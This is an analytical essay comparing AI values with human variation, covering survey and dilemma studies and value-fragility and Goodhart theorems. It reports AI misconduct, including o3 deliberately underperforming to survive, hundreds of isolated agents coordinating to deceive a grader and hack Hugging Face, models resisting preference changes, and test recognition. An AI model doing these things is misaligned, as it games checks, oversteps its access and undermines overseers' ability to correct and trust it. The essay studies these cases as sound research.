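| Carlsmith: concepts come before motives | Has human concepts that training can turn into motives | Probably keeps some humanlike motives, though others may be strange |
| Højmark and colleagues: reward strengthens reward-seeking | Pays less attention to its grader | Sides with its grader more often against users and developers |

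The o3 results fit Byrnes's expectation that reward would erode good behavior learned by imitation. Grace could reply that the training rewarded finished tasks, so it wasn't a fair test of learning from examples of good values. Carlsmith could point out that wanting a good grade is a human motive too. Their predictions differ more clearly about what a model would do if it believed nobody would ever grade it. A model that had learned to value honesty should still keep most of its promises, while one that kept them only for the score would no longer have a reason to.

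Simply telling a model that nobody will find out whether it keeps its promises is unlikely to convince it, because models often suspect that they are being tested. Training it on invented documents that say so might work better. Researchers could then compare how often the model keeps its promises with how often people keep theirs when they are sure nobody will find out.

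## How AI values compare with the spread among people

Most people differ from the average person in some of their values, so a model isn't alien just because it does too. To fall outside the human range, it would have to answer or act in ways that hardly anyone does. Few studies test this directly, and most compare models with group averages instead. As with concepts, the choice of comparison can make the same model look very close to people or very far from them.

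### Opinions

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 survey questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The Pew Research Center had already asked thousands of Americans the same questions, on subjects such as guns, privacy and personal relationships. For each question, the researchers compared the probability a model gave to each answer with the share of people who chose it. They scored the agreement as:

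1 − W/(N − 1)

N is the number of possible answers, and W is the average distance you would have to shift the model's probabilities along the answer scale to match the public's. Suppose everyone in the country answered "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always gave the next answer, "a fair amount," would score 0.67, and one that always gave the last answer, "not at all," would score 0.

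On most topics, the models' answers matched the public's about as closely as Democrats' answers match Republicans' on climate change. All 60 demographic groups in the study, including Mormons and people over 65, were closer to the general public than any model was. Training on human ratings, which is supposed to bring models closer to people, seemed to widen the gap. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had that training, scored between 0.66 and 0.72 for agreement with political groups from very conservative to very liberal, where higher scores mean closer agreement. A small model without that training scored about 0.8 with all of them.

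The study compared groups of people with something more like an individual, so its results don't show that the models are more unusual than any one American. Text-davinci-003 typically gave a single answer a probability above 99 percent, much as a person picks one answer. Suppose 60 percent of the public say yes to a question and 40 percent say no. A group that splits evenly scores 0.9, while a person scores 0.6 for saying yes or 0.4 for saying no. One person's answer can't match a divided public, so an ordinary voter might well score lower than text-davinci-003 did.

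Santurkar and colleagues found that the model's answers had narrowed to the most common views among liberals and moderates. Its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99 percent of the time, which would be normal for one Democrat, but Democrats as a group vary more. On topics like religion, though, its answers were closer to those of conservatives.

Many people mix liberal and conservative views, but some combinations are rare, so a model can be inside the human range on every question and outside it overall. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) points out that earlier studies treated each answer separately and ignored how people's answers go together. Suppose half of a country wants lower taxes and less immigration, and the other half wants neither. A model that answered yes to lower taxes and no to less immigration would give a common answer to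 each question, but nobody in the country would give that combination of answers.

Later studies also found too little variety in models' answers. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports that models' answers to the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, vary less than people's, and that their bias changes from topic to topic. Repeatedly asking one model is therefore a poor substitute for surveying many people.

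Models also struggle to predict what a particular person will say. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) had four models guess individuals' answers to the General Social Survey, an American survey of attitudes. None of them beat a simple lookup based on demographic facts, which was right 59 percent of the time. Even the best statistical method reached only 62 percent, so demographic facts reveal fairly little about anyone's opinions. On the World Values Survey, the models did 14 to 22 percentage points worse than the lookup when they had to give a single answer. Although the study tests models' knowledge of people rather than their own values, it counts somewhat against the hope that AI will understand our values well because it needs to predict us.

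### Moral dilemmas

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. In some, a person's own interests conflicted with the greater good, and the models were more altruistic than the people. In others, following a moral rule conflicted with getting the best overall result, and the models usually favored doing nothing. People showed this omission bias too, but less strongly.

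In a second experiment, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question, even when this meant recommending opposite actions. The people didn't share this bias. A model with the bias might say no when a family asks whether to keep a dying relative on a ventilator, and also say no when they ask whether to switch it off. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models showed both biases in more naturalistic dilemmas too.

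The models' altruism and omission bias put them toward one end of a scale that people are also on. Some of the 285 participants were probably just as altruistic, and a model gives up nothing by recommending a sacrifice. The models' tendency to answer "no" is further from ordinary human judgment, but it doesn't look like a moral principle foreign to people. Developers train chatbots to turn down risky requests, and a model that has learned to be cautious might answer "no" whenever a question sounds serious. This tendency could still do a lot of harm if people rely on the model's advice.

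Comparisons with people from many countries give similar results. In 2018, the Moral Machine project reported about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Kazuhiro Takemoto later gave similar dilemmas to several language models. Like most people, the models generally chose to save humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but their preferences tended to be more uncompromising. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials with nine models and found that different models favored different groups of people, and that these preferences also changed with the kind of dilemma.

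### Preferences inferred from choices

People's choices sometimes reveal preferences that they wouldn't admit to. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed the models pairs of descriptions and asked which event they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out.

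They gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x), meaning how much the model seems to want it, and a variance σ²(x), because models don't always choose the same way. The probability that a model prefers x to y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

The standard function Φ turns a difference of zero into 50 percent and a large positive difference into nearly 100 percent. If some set of utilities predicts most of a model's choices, its preferences are fairly consistent.

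Larger models had more consistent preferences. The largest had circular preferences, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, less than 1 percent of the time. They also tended to follow their preferences when they answered open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. Across these questions, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

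Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, and its own wellbeing more than a middle-class American's. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if you ask it directly.

Nobody chose between ten Americans and one Japanese person on GPT-4o's behalf, so its preference is real in some sense, but the ratio is easy to misread. The researchers calculated it by assuming that the utility of saving N lives in a country is:

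U(N) = a ln(N) + b

If a is the same for Japan and the United States, the number of American lives worth one Japanese life is e^((b_Japan − b_US)/a). This number can be large because b differs a lot between the countries or because a is small, meaning that the number of lives saved has little effect on the model's choices. Suppose a model chose to save ten Americans over one only 60 percent of the time, and chose one Japanese person over one American equally often. If all the outcomes had the same variance, the formula would give an exchange rate of ten to one, even though the model only slightly favored Japan.

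People can also be insensitive to numbers. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues found that people would pay about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, and $88 to save 200,000. Some exchange rates inferred this way from people's answers might look just as shocking. We can't tell whether GPT-4o's ratios are outside the human range without human answers to the same questions.

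The wording of the question could also have affected the results. The models had to answer "A" or "B," so they couldn't say that two lives matter equally. Swapping the order corrects for a preference for the first option, but not for other features of the question. *Probable but Not Valid* cites research in which wording changes that don't affect people changed models' survey answers. But *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* describes a 2025 study in which models' sensitivity to wording resembled human biases. Either way, a preference that depends on how a question is phrased is weaker evidence of a lasting value than one that holds across many phrasings.

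Some other results from *Utility Engineering* look quite human. Like people, larger models discounted future money steeply at first and then more slowly. They mostly disliked outcomes that would give an AI power through physical force. They were also more opposed than smaller models to having their strongest preferences reversed. This is worrying in an AI but would be normal in a person. Carlsmith points out that people generally resist death and brainwashing. A model could therefore be well inside the human range and still be hard to correct.

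### Expert judgment

Experts' values affect decisions such as which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models make these decisions the way experienced AI safety researchers do. The researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Models had to identify which of two proposals the researchers preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs of proposals, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers.

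The human figure depends heavily on which pairs of proposals went into the test. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 68 percent when Baig and colleagues used only post-discussion scores that the researchers felt strongly confident about, and to 77 percent when they also kept only pairs whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. This is a sensible way to build a test, since there is no clear right answer when the experts disagree, but it means that the gap between 60 and 77 percent applies to fairly clear cases. On an ordinary pair, the researchers' first impressions matched each other's only slightly more often than chance, so a model that guessed at random would do almost as well.

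Each model's score is also uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction, because there are only 92 pairs. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal. The commenter thought that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

Fable 5's errors may be more informative than its total score. It correctly judged about 69 percent of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions, which leaves about 4 correct answers on the 18 pairs in which both answered the same question. Guessing would do that badly less than 2 percent of the time. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, on same-question pairs, models focus too much on how well a proposal answers the question. An experienced researcher might prefer a proposal that drifts from the question but would teach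 us something. If so, Fable 5 was consistently applying a different standard from the researchers'.

### Why answers may not reveal values

Santurkar and colleagues don't regard models as having opinions of their own, only as reflecting those of the people who helped to make them. A model can write in many voices, but developers train it to answer as one character, usually a helpful assistant. If you ask for its opinion on the death penalty, it gives an answer that this character would plausibly give.

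*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) put questions from the European Social Survey to several models, 20 times each. For 21 of the questions, the model read a short description of a person and had to say how much that person "is or is not like you." A human respondent knows who "you" means, but for a model it might mean the assistant character, the typical writer of such answers, or whoever the conversation so far suggests.

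The assistant character's values still matter, because that character is what people use. An actor who played a doctor and treated real patients would need good medical judgment, whatever he thought in private. But a model can change characters more easily than a person can, so the assistant's answers to a questionnaire may not predict what the model will do in a very different setting.

Models may also notice that they are being tested. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* warned that finding no failures in tests didn't establish that the model was reliable elsewhere, partly because it could sometimes recognize a test. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognizing tests. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the earlier model was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without mentioning it in its written reasoning. People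 also behave better when they think someone is watching, but we have thousands of years of experience with what people do in private and only a few years of experience with AI.

One way around this is to test whether a model's conduct changes with details that shouldn't matter. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes a test in which the safe way to do a task kept failing and a harmful shortcut worked. On average, models took the shortcut 18.6 percent of the time without pressure and 46.9 percent under pressure. The harmful tool's name also mattered. Under maximum pressure, OpenAI's o3 chose the tool 10.5 percent of the time when its name sounded dangerous and 40.3 percent when it sounded innocent, although the model had information about the consequences in both cases.

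Pressure and euphemisms affect people too. An accountant who would never "falsify the records" might agree to "smooth the numbers" at the end of a bad quarter. The test had no human participants, so it can't show whether o3 is more easily swayed than people are. But it does show that o3's answer to "Would you use a dangerous tool?" would be a poor guide to what it does.

A model's actions can differ even more from its words when it controls a machine. *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (Leong, 2026) reports an experiment in which the evaluation company Robocurve connected models to robot arms and told them to do hazardous things. GPT-6 Astra attempted 97 of 100, including heating a canister of compressed gas and mixing bleach with ammonia, which makes a toxic gas. A co-founder of Robocurve says such models consistently refuse harmful requests in a chat.

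The headline is about stabbing a doll, which is about the least worrying of these tasks because it hurts nobody, and many people would do it if a researcher asked. Claude Fable 5.1 refused only in the trials with the doll and never when asked to mix bleach with ammonia. Most adults who understood the dangers would probably stab the doll and refuse to mix the chemicals. The model may have recognized something that looked like violence against a baby but not a routine household action that can kill. A model can easily explain what happens when you mix bleach with ammonia, but that knowledge wasn't enough to make this one refuse.

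### What models do when they misbehave

Carlsmith wrote in late 2025 that when AI models misbehave, such as by deceiving people or resisting shutdown, they mostly do so for recognizable reasons. They were trying to finish a task, be helpful or harmless, or act out a character that people would recognize. Some may also have come to want power or survival for its own sake. He hadn't yet seen especially worrying cases of an AI pursuing a goal that seemed strange, though he thought this could change fast.

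The transcripts that Apollo Research and OpenAI published in September 2025 gave him a different impression. They recorded the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 during tests of whether it would scheme, that is, secretly pursue its own aims. In one test, o3 found a document suggesting that developers wouldn't release a model that did too well at chemistry. It deliberately gave wrong answers, and the reason it wrote down was that it wanted to survive. That motive is familiar, but much of the language is strange. The model used words such as "illusions," "vantage" and "disclaim" where they made little sense, and referred to "watchers" who might be observing it.

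Carlsmith says the transcripts gave him a fairly creepy sense of a "strange, alien mind," but he considers it an open question how to interpret them. Strange language doesn't necessarily mean strange values. Developers reward a model mainly for its final answer, so its reasoning can drift into a private shorthand, and a person's own notes might also be hard for a stranger to understand. However, it becomes harder to check that the motive behind the reasoning is as familiar as it looks when the reasoning is harder to read.

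A much larger incident tested his observation in July 2026. OpenAI had given many AI agents hacking tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym. An agent had to submit a secret code, called a flag, to prove that it had broken into a program. Some of the tasks were impossible, but the benchmark's designers didn't know this. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, set up a shared message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models.

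Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. They could have submitted those flags for full marks, but they had read a paper about the benchmark and believed that an automated scorer would check their records to see how they got each flag. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, but the agents spent days trying to deceive it and broke into Hugging Face largely to find out how it worked.

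METR had AI systems read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack around its busiest hour for new recruits. Most agents had several reasons:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever they could find | 44 |
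| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of them. This fits the evidence that training by reward can make models care about their grader. Teachers can have the same motive. In 2011, Georgia investigators named 178 Atlanta teachers and principals who had taken part in cheating on their students' tests, some by correcting the answer sheets. They too wanted better scores, worked together and tried to hide the cheating.

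The agents' willingness to sacrifice themselves for the group is less familiar. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn how the scorer worked. Other agents recruited them, often choosing those with little computing budget left, and sometimes pressured them. One hesitated because its "gut" told it not to waste its remaining budget, but decided that fairness to the others required keeping its promise. People also make sacrifices for their comrades, though rarely to learn how a test is scored. But an agent whose run is about to end anyway gives up much less than a person who risks their life.

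Carlsmith's observation mostly holds in this case, because the agents' goals were recognizable even though their conduct was extreme. But the evidence about their motives has serious limits. METR relied heavily on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts, and agents running on that model had taken part in the incident. METR couldn't question the unreleased model behind most of the activity, and its agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behavior arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one commenter objected that the report wasn't truly independent because OpenAI could redact it. The agents' written reasoning also may not include everything that influenced them.

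Other models might have behaved quite differently. In December 2026, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported on the safety company Gray Swan's tests of how often models cheat to get a good score. Across 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers' choices apparently make a big difference, although a model could also have a low rate because it recognizes tests and cheats less during them.

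Copies of the same model seem to vary much less. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. METR found that agents often recognized that their actions were out of bounds, but this rarely stopped them. At least one agent did refuse, reasoning that the activity was malicious. You would hope for more refusals among 533 people, because their upbringings and consciences differ. Most of these agents had the same training, so a reason that convinced one to join would probably convince the others.

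## How much difference is too much if one agent controls the future

An agent with strange values does limited harm while others can refuse it, compete with it or switch it off. Yudkowsky expects AI to remove those limits. In the future he considers most likely, one system quickly outgrows every rival and then arranges everything the way it wants. Kokotajlo's question about how much difference is too much then becomes how bad the future would be if its only ruler had values slightly unlike ours.

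### Why losing one value might ruin everything

*Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) makes the case for value fragility. It imagines a mind with nearly all of human morality except boredom, our wish not to do the same thing over and over. That mind finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. Another mind knows which feelings people enjoy most but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it keeps feeling that it has helped a friend without ever helping one. A third mind doesn't care whether anyone is conscious, and it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy.

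His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human values have many parts, and several of them are essential. If one of these is missing, the others can't make up for it.
2. A mind doesn't acquire these parts just by being intelligent, and a mind without them has no reason to add them later.
3. Whoever controls the future will optimize it very hard.
4. So unless that agent has inherited human values in detail, the future will contain almost nothing worthwhile.

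The second premise has the most support. In Yudkowsky and Soares's cheesecake example, the AI knows that people would find its life tedious but has no reason to change, and it can search for better recipes without ever feeling bored.

The third premise is an assumption about what kind of agent will control the future. Grace thinks many useful AI systems would pursue a goal without taking every opportunity to advance it. A system that tries to make Walmart profitable might plan and forecast like a good executive but never consider using nanotechnology to manipulate shoppers' brains. If such a system controlled the future, it might leave most of the universe alone.

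The first premise is narrower than people often think, because Yudkowsky says that only some losses would be fatal. In *In Praise of Boredom*, from the same year, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, and says we might want to befriend an alien species that had evolved just these few, even if it differed from us in many other ways. But Carlsmith points out that Yudkowsky sometimes makes a broader claim. Yudkowsky expected that randomly changing an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness would make the value of the resulting future fall off rapidly. On that view almost any error is fatal, and it's hard to see why this would apply only to AI.

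### Whether people would fail the same test

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith looks for a general reason to believe the broader claim. Two sets of values might agree closely about the options people normally face, but a powerful optimizer searches vastly more options, and the agreement may break down there. The option that scores highest on one set of values might then be no better than a random option on the other. Most random arrangements of matter contain no life, so in that case a ruler with slightly wrong values would produce something worthless. AI researchers call this extremal Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target.

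This argument sets no minimum difference in values, so it applies to your neighbor as well as to an AI that wants paperclips. Carlsmith says that some of his friends would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life of perfect experiences inside a machine. By Yudkowsky's standards, these friends would ruin the future if they controlled it. Utilitarians who want as much pleasure as possible might split into factions with slightly different definitions of perfect pleasure, and each faction would find the others' universe worthless. The argument even applies to you a year from now, if reading a few books or falling in love has changed your values.

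Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander on why people don't notice in daily life how much their moral systems differ. Every moral system has to fit the same familiar cases, so nearly all of them approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor. They disagree about extreme cases. One kind of utilitarian would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and one kind of religious believer would have everyone sing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Alexander compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco area that share a track for many stops but end in different cities, so passengers going only a few stops don't need to know which line they are on.

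AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* describes how differences between people's values could be dangerous even if AI had no values of its own. A utilitarian and a Christian might work together to reduce poverty. But with AI to carry out their wishes, each might create a future that the other would regard as a terrible loss. The utilitarian might replace people with machines that produce pleasure efficiently, and the Christian might devote most of the world's resources to glorifying God.

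These examples take one principle from each moral system and drop the rest. Most Christians would be appalled by the jeweled cubes, because they also care about their children, gardens and people's freedom to leave. Someone who holds many principles has a reason not to take any one of them too far. But some real disagreements are nearly as stark. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians care most about preventing suffering and might prefer a universe with nobody in it. Carlsmith notes that the two groups are alike even in how they think and which blogs they read.

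Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do much better than a paperclip maximizer if they controlled the future. If he's right, something must limit the argument in the human case, and it would help to know whether the same thing could limit it for AI.

### Whether reflection or satisfaction would help

People's values might converge if they learned more and resolved their inner conflicts. Today's disagreements would then matter much less, at least if the ruler went through that reflection. Carlsmith calls strong convergence a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. The usual arguments for pessimism about AI also count against convergence. Yudkowsky argues that wrong predictions lead a mind to correct its false beliefs, but nothing corrects its values in the same way. Soares expects an AI's mind to have many conflicting parts, so that its final goals depend on exactly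 how it resolves those conflicts, and Carlsmith replies that human minds look like that too.

People start out more like each other than like an AI, which might lead them to resolve their conflicts in similar ways. But they can still reach different conclusions. After thousands of years of moral philosophy, people still disagree about whether it would be good to live in an experience machine.

Values could also saturate, meaning that beyond some point more resources add very little. Suppose a selfish king's satisfaction from owning x planets is x/(x + 1). One planet gives him half of the maximum satisfaction, and 99 planets give him 99 percent. Our galaxy probably has more than a hundred billion planets, so he could give nearly all of them away and hardly notice. If he cares even slightly about strangers, they might do quite well.

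Once the king's limited desires are satisfied, though, the remaining resources go to whatever he wants without limit. If he has even a mild wish for the largest possible monument to himself, nearly the whole galaxy becomes a monument. Two unlimited desires can also conflict without contradicting each other. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but the two might still fight over the energy needed to make them.

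Carlsmith asks whether developers could make an AI's values saturate too, if that is what makes human rulers tolerable. That seems worth trying. An AI with rather alien tastes that one solar system could satisfy might be safer to live with than a person with ordinary-sounding but unlimited ambitions.

### Human values as a region

Grace thinks an AI's values may be able to differ from ours by more than Yudkowsky suggests before its control of the future becomes dangerous. People would probably still disagree somewhat after any amount of reflection, so human values cover a range. If an AI's values fall within that range, she argues, we should expect its rule to be no worse than rule by some other human. Even one person's values may cover a range, because the conclusions you reach could depend on accidents such as which book you read first. An AI whose values differed a little from yours might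 therefore hold values you could have reached yourself.

This is a good reply to anyone who says that alignment has to be perfect. But knowing that an AI would be no worse than a stranger isn't much comfort if rule by a stranger would be terrible. Grace accepts that the loss might be huge if the future you would choose is vastly better than the one a stranger would choose, but she says you should then worry about a more general problem than AI. An AI could also be within the human range on each value but have a combination of values outside that range, as with survey answers.

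Grace's other reply is that Yudkowsky's examples involve the wrong kind of error. He removes one value completely and leaves the others intact. A programmer writing a list of human values might make that error, for example by forgetting boredom, but an AI that learned human values from examples should get each of them slightly wrong. Grace compares this to a network that has learned to draw faces from photographs. It almost never leaves out the nose, and although it makes many small errors, the result still looks like a face.

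She says she can't describe a slight error that would be a disaster. It's hard to believe that an AI would ruin the universe by giving satisfaction a little too much weight relative to joy. The most worrying possibility she mentions is an AI that notices how rarely we change things, concludes that we like them as they are, and suppresses every attempt to improve them. That mistake might look small until the AI had the power to act on it.

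Her comparison with faces leaves out what can happen when someone searches for an extreme. The networks she describes produce typical faces. A ruler who wants the best possible future is more like someone searching for the picture that a face-recognizing network scores highest, and that search can produce a pattern nobody would call a face. An AI that has learned to act as a decent person would on a typical day may therefore be much safer than one that has learned the same values and searches for whatever satisfies them most.

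### Small errors with small and large effects

A simple calculation shows that Grace and Yudkowsky can both be right about their own examples. Suppose a ruler divides one unit of resources between two goods, such as pleasure (a) and variety (b), and the true value of the result is √(a × b). The best choice is an even split, and the result is worthless if either good is missing.

| Share for a | Share for b | Percent of the best possible value |
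|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 100 |
| 40% | 60% | 98 |
| 20% | 80% | 80 |
| 10% | 90% | 60 |
| 1% | 99% | 20 |
| 0% | 100% | 0 |

A ruler who gets the balance between goods wrong by ten percentage points loses only 2 percent of the value, but one who leaves out a good entirely loses all of it.

But a ruler can also give both goods nearly equal weight, as it should, and still produce nothing of value. Suppose it tries to maximize 0.49a + 0.51b. It always values another unit of b slightly more than another unit of a, so it puts all its resources into b, and the true value is zero. Its mistake was to think that one good could replace the other. Asking it how important pleasure and variety are would not reveal this mistake, because its answer would be almost right.

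Searching harder doesn't always make a slightly wrong goal disastrous, because the effect depends on how the error is distributed. Suppose a ruler chooses one future from a million using an imperfect measure that has a correlation of 0.9 with true value. If both follow a bell curve, the best of the million is about 4.9 standard deviations better than the average future. The one with the highest score is on average 0.9 × 4.9 ≈ 4.4 standard deviations better, which is 90 percent of the possible gain. If the ruler searches a billion futures instead, the expected result improves to about 5.5 standard deviations.

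Suppose instead that the proxy is exactly right for nearly every future, but for one in 100,000 it contains a random error with a standard deviation of 150. The correlation is still about 0.9. Among a million futures, about ten have these errors, and the largest overestimate is usually in the hundreds. The ruler nearly always picks the future with that overestimate, however good or bad it really is, and so gets only about 1 percent of the possible gain. Someone who tested the proxy on a thousand futures beforehand would have a 99 percent chance of finding no errors.

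Losing the gain leaves something like an average future, and how bad that is depends on the options. The average future is mediocre if all million are ways to run a country much like today's. But if they include every way to arrange the atoms in the solar system, almost none of them contain people.

### What the theorems show

Researchers have proved more general results about each of these errors. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a person who gives a robot a goal that leaves out some of the things they care about. Everything they care about competes for limited resources. If the robot's optimization settles into a final state, everything the goal leaves out ends at its minimum, because the robot could use up anything above that minimum to get more of something the goal includes.

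The paper also shows that optimization eventually pushes the owner's wellbeing below any given level under two conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and something the goal leaves out must be able to get bad enough to lower wellbeing that far.

The second condition makes a big difference in their example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community wellbeing. The total value is the sum of the four scores, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best result is 5 for each, for a total of 20. If no score can fall below zero, a system that counts only revenue and engagement ends with about 7.1 for each of those and nothing for the others, for a total of 14.1. That loss is serious but not catastrophic, because losses can be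 unlimited only if something can keep getting worse.

To remedy an incomplete goal, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that the robot leave unchanged everything the goal omits, or that the owner keep updating the goal. Updating works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't stop them from changing its goal, so updating isn't possible once a ruler has escaped everyone's control.

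Other theorems concern the size of errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the danger of optimizing a measure depends on the tail of its error, meaning how often extreme errors occur. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended this to errors that depend on the goal. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error, and calculate the average of G among options whose measure exceeds a threshold m, as m rises without limit.

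| Result | What happens as the agent optimizes the measure |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The measure stays informative, and the true goal reaches its maximum |
| Benign | The measure becomes uninformative, but the true goal still reaches its maximum |
| Weak | The true goal stays below its maximum |
| Strong | The true goal falls to its minimum |

If the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the result is benign. For large m:

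average G ≈ m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

Here a and b are the variances of the goal and the error, and c is their covariance, which is zero if they are unrelated. With a = 1, b = 0.23 and c = 0, a correlation of about 0.9, each extra point on the measure comes with about 0.81 points of true value. The measure hardly helps to identify the best of the very top options, but all of them are excellent.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case with a strong effect, in which the largest errors tend to occur where the true goal is lowest. As the threshold m rises, the average value of the true goal falls toward zero, its minimum, in proportion to 1/m^(k − 1), where a higher k means that extreme errors are rarer. With k = 3, doubling the threshold cuts the average to a quarter. In this example, the goal falls faster when extreme errors are rarer, because a large error is then stronger evidence that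 the goal is low. The Atlanta cheating scandal partly fit this pattern, since the most impressive test scores could come from classes where teachers had corrected the answers because the students had learned so little.

If an AI rates people who can't complain as the happiest, searching harder for "a happy population" will lead it to outcomes where people are worst off. This might be the most worrying kind of error in a powerful AI.

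Researchers have also tried to measure how far apart two goals are. They often express a goal as a reward function, a formula that scores what an agent does. Subtracting one reward function from another can be misleading. If one gives 100 times as many points as the other for everything, the scores are very different but favor the same behavior. Two functions that favor opposite behavior can also look nearly identical if all their scores are tiny. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) avoids these problems by removing the differences that don't affect which behavior scores higher, scaling both functions to the same size, and then measuring the distance. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) describes a version that runs from 0, where the functions rank every course of action the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite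 ways. Almost all pairs are in between and roughly unrelated.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance puts both an upper and a lower limit on the worst-case loss from optimizing the wrong function. A small enough distance guarantees a small loss, however capable the agent is. So when someone can write down the goals and options in full, a small enough difference cannot ruin everything.

However, the distance depends on the environment. Suppose two people rank a hundred familiar futures almost identically, and then a new technology makes possible a future that one would love and the other would find horrifying. The distance between their goals jumps, although neither has changed their mind. To apply STARC to a ruler of the universe, you would need a formula for human values and a list of everything the ruler could do, and nobody has either.

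*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) comes closest to proving a general version of value fragility. It models an agent with a fixed goal that depends only on outcomes, as when a company rewards an AI for curing cancer by whatever means work. Catastrophe in this model results from the agent's competence, since a humanoid robot with an untrained network just falls over, while a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the whole world. In one example, an AI manages software for a power grid with the goal of reducing outages. Most outages happen because safety equipment shuts the power off, so the AI makes that equipment less sensitive, which raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

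They calculate how much information about people's preferences a safe goal must contain:

bits needed ≥ D/p

Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the worlds the agent might find itself in, and p is the highest of these chances. If most outcomes are out of reach in most worlds, p is tiny, and the goal has to specify good alternatives for a huge number of situations. D measures how far a safe result is from what an agent would achieve by optimizing an arbitrary goal. If outcomes are scored from 0 to 1, with a safe result at 0.5 and an arbitrary goal yielding about 0.001, D is about 4 bits. With p at one in a billion, the goal then needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte.

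Language models train on much more text than that, though only some of it concerns what people value. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that the amount needed could be far larger, because describing one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and a safe goal might have to cover millions or billions of such outcomes.

The proof assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. But human values are related, so someone who knows that you would hate to lose your left hand can make a good guess about your right. Grace's point about faces is that trained networks are good at this kind of generalization. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes and argue that grouping is unlikely to help much, but they still assume that the groups are independent. The theorem is therefore strong evidence against giving a superintelligent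 agent a fixed goal with little structure, but much weaker evidence about an agent that has learned how human values are related.

They also prove that a limited agent can do better than one that does nothing, even if its goal contains very little information about what people want. Any fixed goal that isn't nearly perfect may be useful at one level of optimization and disastrous at a higher one.

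### A human ruler or an AI ruler

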